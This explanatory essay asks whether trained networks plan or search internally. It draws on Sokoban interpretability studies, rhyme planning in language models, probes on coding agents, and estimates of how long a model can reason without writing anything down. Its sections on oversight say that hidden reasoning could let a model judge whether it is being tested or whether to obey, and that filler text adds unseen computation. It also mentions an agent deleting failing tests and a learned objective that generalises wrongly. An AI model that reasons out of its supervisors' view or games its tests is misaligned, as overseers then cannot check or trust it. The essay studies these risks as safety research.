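The clearest evidence that training can produce internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of recurrent network called DRC, which usually runs three layers three times before each move. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with no search code and no built-in model of the game.

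Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move. During training, the probes began to detect these routes at about the same time as the network began to solve extra levels after waiting.

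To test whether the network used the routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. They then edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. Edits to the last layer made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

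In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. The plan in its activations changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so the circling apparently gave the network more time to compute before it made an irreversible push.

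A plan in this sense is only a sequence of future actions. To search, the network must produce several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no representation of how good each plan was.

A year later, some of the same researchers examined the network's weights and found much of the missing mechanism. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of activations that each represent movement in one direction at each square. The weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few squares, which lets another route replace it. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other until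 only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

The network compares possible futures internally, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. The comparison is crude. A route's strength doesn't measure its length, and shorter routes usually win only because they connect a box to a target sooner. But the network does build alternatives, discard bad ones and act on what is left, and it learned to do so from rewards alone.

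### Planned rhymes

Language models show a more limited kind of planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with another word and changed the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a planned word of their own into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

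Two candidate words were active at once, which resembles the beginning of a search. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each word and then picked the better one. The model could have settled on whichever word best fitted the rhyme and the subject, and then written the line to end on that word.

The result also varies between models. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme about 40% of the time by editing the activations at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. These models seem to have represented the rhyme sound without using it to shape the rest of the line.

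### What differs for coding agents

Sokoban fits all three premises unusually well. A short-sighted push can make a level unsolvable, and the network trained on 900,000 different levels, so it had little opportunity to memorise solutions. It also couldn't write notes, run tests or undo a push. The experiments therefore show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce internal search when a task offers few other ways to look ahead, whereas a coding agent has several.

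The rules of Sokoban also make prediction easy. What happens on a square depends almost entirely on its neighbours, so a few small sets of weights, applied at every square, can represent the effect of a push. Changing a database's interface has effects that no comparably small set of weights could represent. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

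The most relevant study of coding agents is *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, by Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026). They recorded the activations of two mid-sized open models over 22,714 runs on real repositories and trained probes to predict properties of the code, such as whether it passed its tests. The probes predicted the outcome of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues take this to mean that the agents have an idea of programs they have not yet written.

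The probes may have seemed to predict the future because they detected whether the current code worked. A typical run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code 25 steps later was often the same or differed by a single change. The probes could also have detected how hard a task was, the same problem that makes published failure predictors look better than they are. To show that an agent anticipates an edit, researchers would have to predict which of two attempts at the same task will go on to make the correct edit.

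*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes detecting information about the future with a probe from finding where in the network that information affects the output. The Sokoban studies edited activations to show where it affects the output. Probes alone, like those that detected future edits in coding agents, can show only that the information is present.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also used probes, in this case on a navigation agent's activations before and after it reasoned in writing. After the reasoning, a probe could identify which of four possible moves came next 66% of the time. The activations from before the reasoning were more informative about longer sequences, giving the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The agent apparently started with a rough route in its activations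 and used the text mainly to settle the next move. That route is a single plan, and the probe didn't show the agent comparing it with others.

### Minutes of work without written steps

Redwood Research's figure of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning comes from tests of 14 models, going back to GPT-2, on 43 benchmarks. The researchers timed people or used existing timings for some questions, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The 50% time horizon without written reasoning had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the 373-day rate continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

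GPT-6 Astra already appears well above that trend, at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on ten of its 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit a curve. For the questions with very short answers, the ordinary fit gives two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, and assuming Astra fails them all, lowers this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks it had mastered gives nine minutes.

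With written reasoning and tools, Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is 40 hours, or 60 to 160 times as long as 15 to 40 minutes. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different kinds of task, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Redwood Research also compares its doubling time of 373 days with 182 days for agent tasks, and attributes the difference to models improving mostly through written reasoning since GPT-4.

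The gap is good evidence that most of the work in a week-long task has to go through text, tools or files, all of which a supervisor can read. But the limit applies to each stretch between written results, not to the whole task. An agent that takes 500 actions could do a few minutes' worth of unwritten work before each one, which might be enough to compare two storage layouts. Redwood Research thinks three minutes could be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to work out whether it is being tested, but probably not to make complex long-term plans to gain power.

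The gap can't show whether any of this reasoning is search, because an agent can write for hours while choosing every step greedily, or it can write out a tree of options. Reasoning that isn't written down may not be search either. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly without writing anything down, but each lookup led to exactly one next lookup, so there were no alternatives to compare.

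Puzzles in which people must try alternatives gave much shorter horizons. Astra's was about a minute for chess puzzles, a minute and a half for Sudoku and 17 seconds for the Tower of London, where the player rearranges balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. These figures suggest that the overall horizon overstates how much Astra can search silently. The puzzle horizons may soon rise, since Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5.

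Astra's score on competition mathematics also rose by about 12 percentage points when its prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model computes nothing useful while it processes meaningless text.

### A network that searches may have a harmless goal

A satellite navigation system searches through thousands of routes for the fastest and has no other objective. Whether search is dangerous depends on what the system searches for, how widely it applies that objective and what it can do.

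Hubinger and colleagues worry that training might leave a network with the wrong objective. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward in training. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently find its way to the chairs. Search makes the mistake worse because it lets the agent pursue the wrong objective in unfamiliar places.

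The Sokoban network's learned objective differs slightly from its reward. The reward included a penalty for every step, but the values the network uses to compare routes ignore their length. This mismatch is harmless because the network usually finds short routes anyway, so it isn't evidence that such mismatches will be dangerous.

Harmful behaviour doesn't require search. An agent that has learned to delete failing tests can do so without comparing the outcomes of different actions. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent goals, but say in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals. Evidence of internal search in a coding agent would therefore be a reason to examine its objectives, but evidence against it would not show that the agent was safe.

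### Observations that would change the estimate

The most direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on tasks with deep choices and the other on tasks with the same human completion time and number of steps but only shallow choices. During training, both copies would have the same tools and could reason in writing. Researchers would then give both unfamiliar search puzzles and forbid written reasoning. If the first copy had improved much more, that would be evidence that training on deep choices favours internal search. Equal improvement would suggest that task length, or training in general, was responsible.

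Varying how many kinds of deep choice an agent is trained on would test the reasoning behind the formula. If an agent trained on twenty kinds of design problem handles only those twenty well, it has probably learned habits. If its performance on new kinds jumps once the training set is diverse enough, it is more likely to have learned a general procedure, and researchers could then check whether it carries out that procedure in text.

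Editing activations could show whether a coding agent compares options without writing them down. Suppose an agent must choose between two storage layouts, and researchers find that it represents the later failure of one before writing about either. If erasing that representation makes the agent choose the failing layout but leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, the agent was looking ahead internally. Finding representations of both layouts' consequences, and a mechanism that chooses between them, would be evidence of search as strong as that from Sokoban. If the choice changes only when researchers alter the written reasoning, the estimate for internal search should fall.

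Training agents with a penalty on the amount of text they write would also be informative. If they still make good deep choices of unfamiliar kinds, some of the comparison between options has probably moved into the activations. If those choices get worse while familiar ones stay good, the agents are relying mostly on intuition when they write less.
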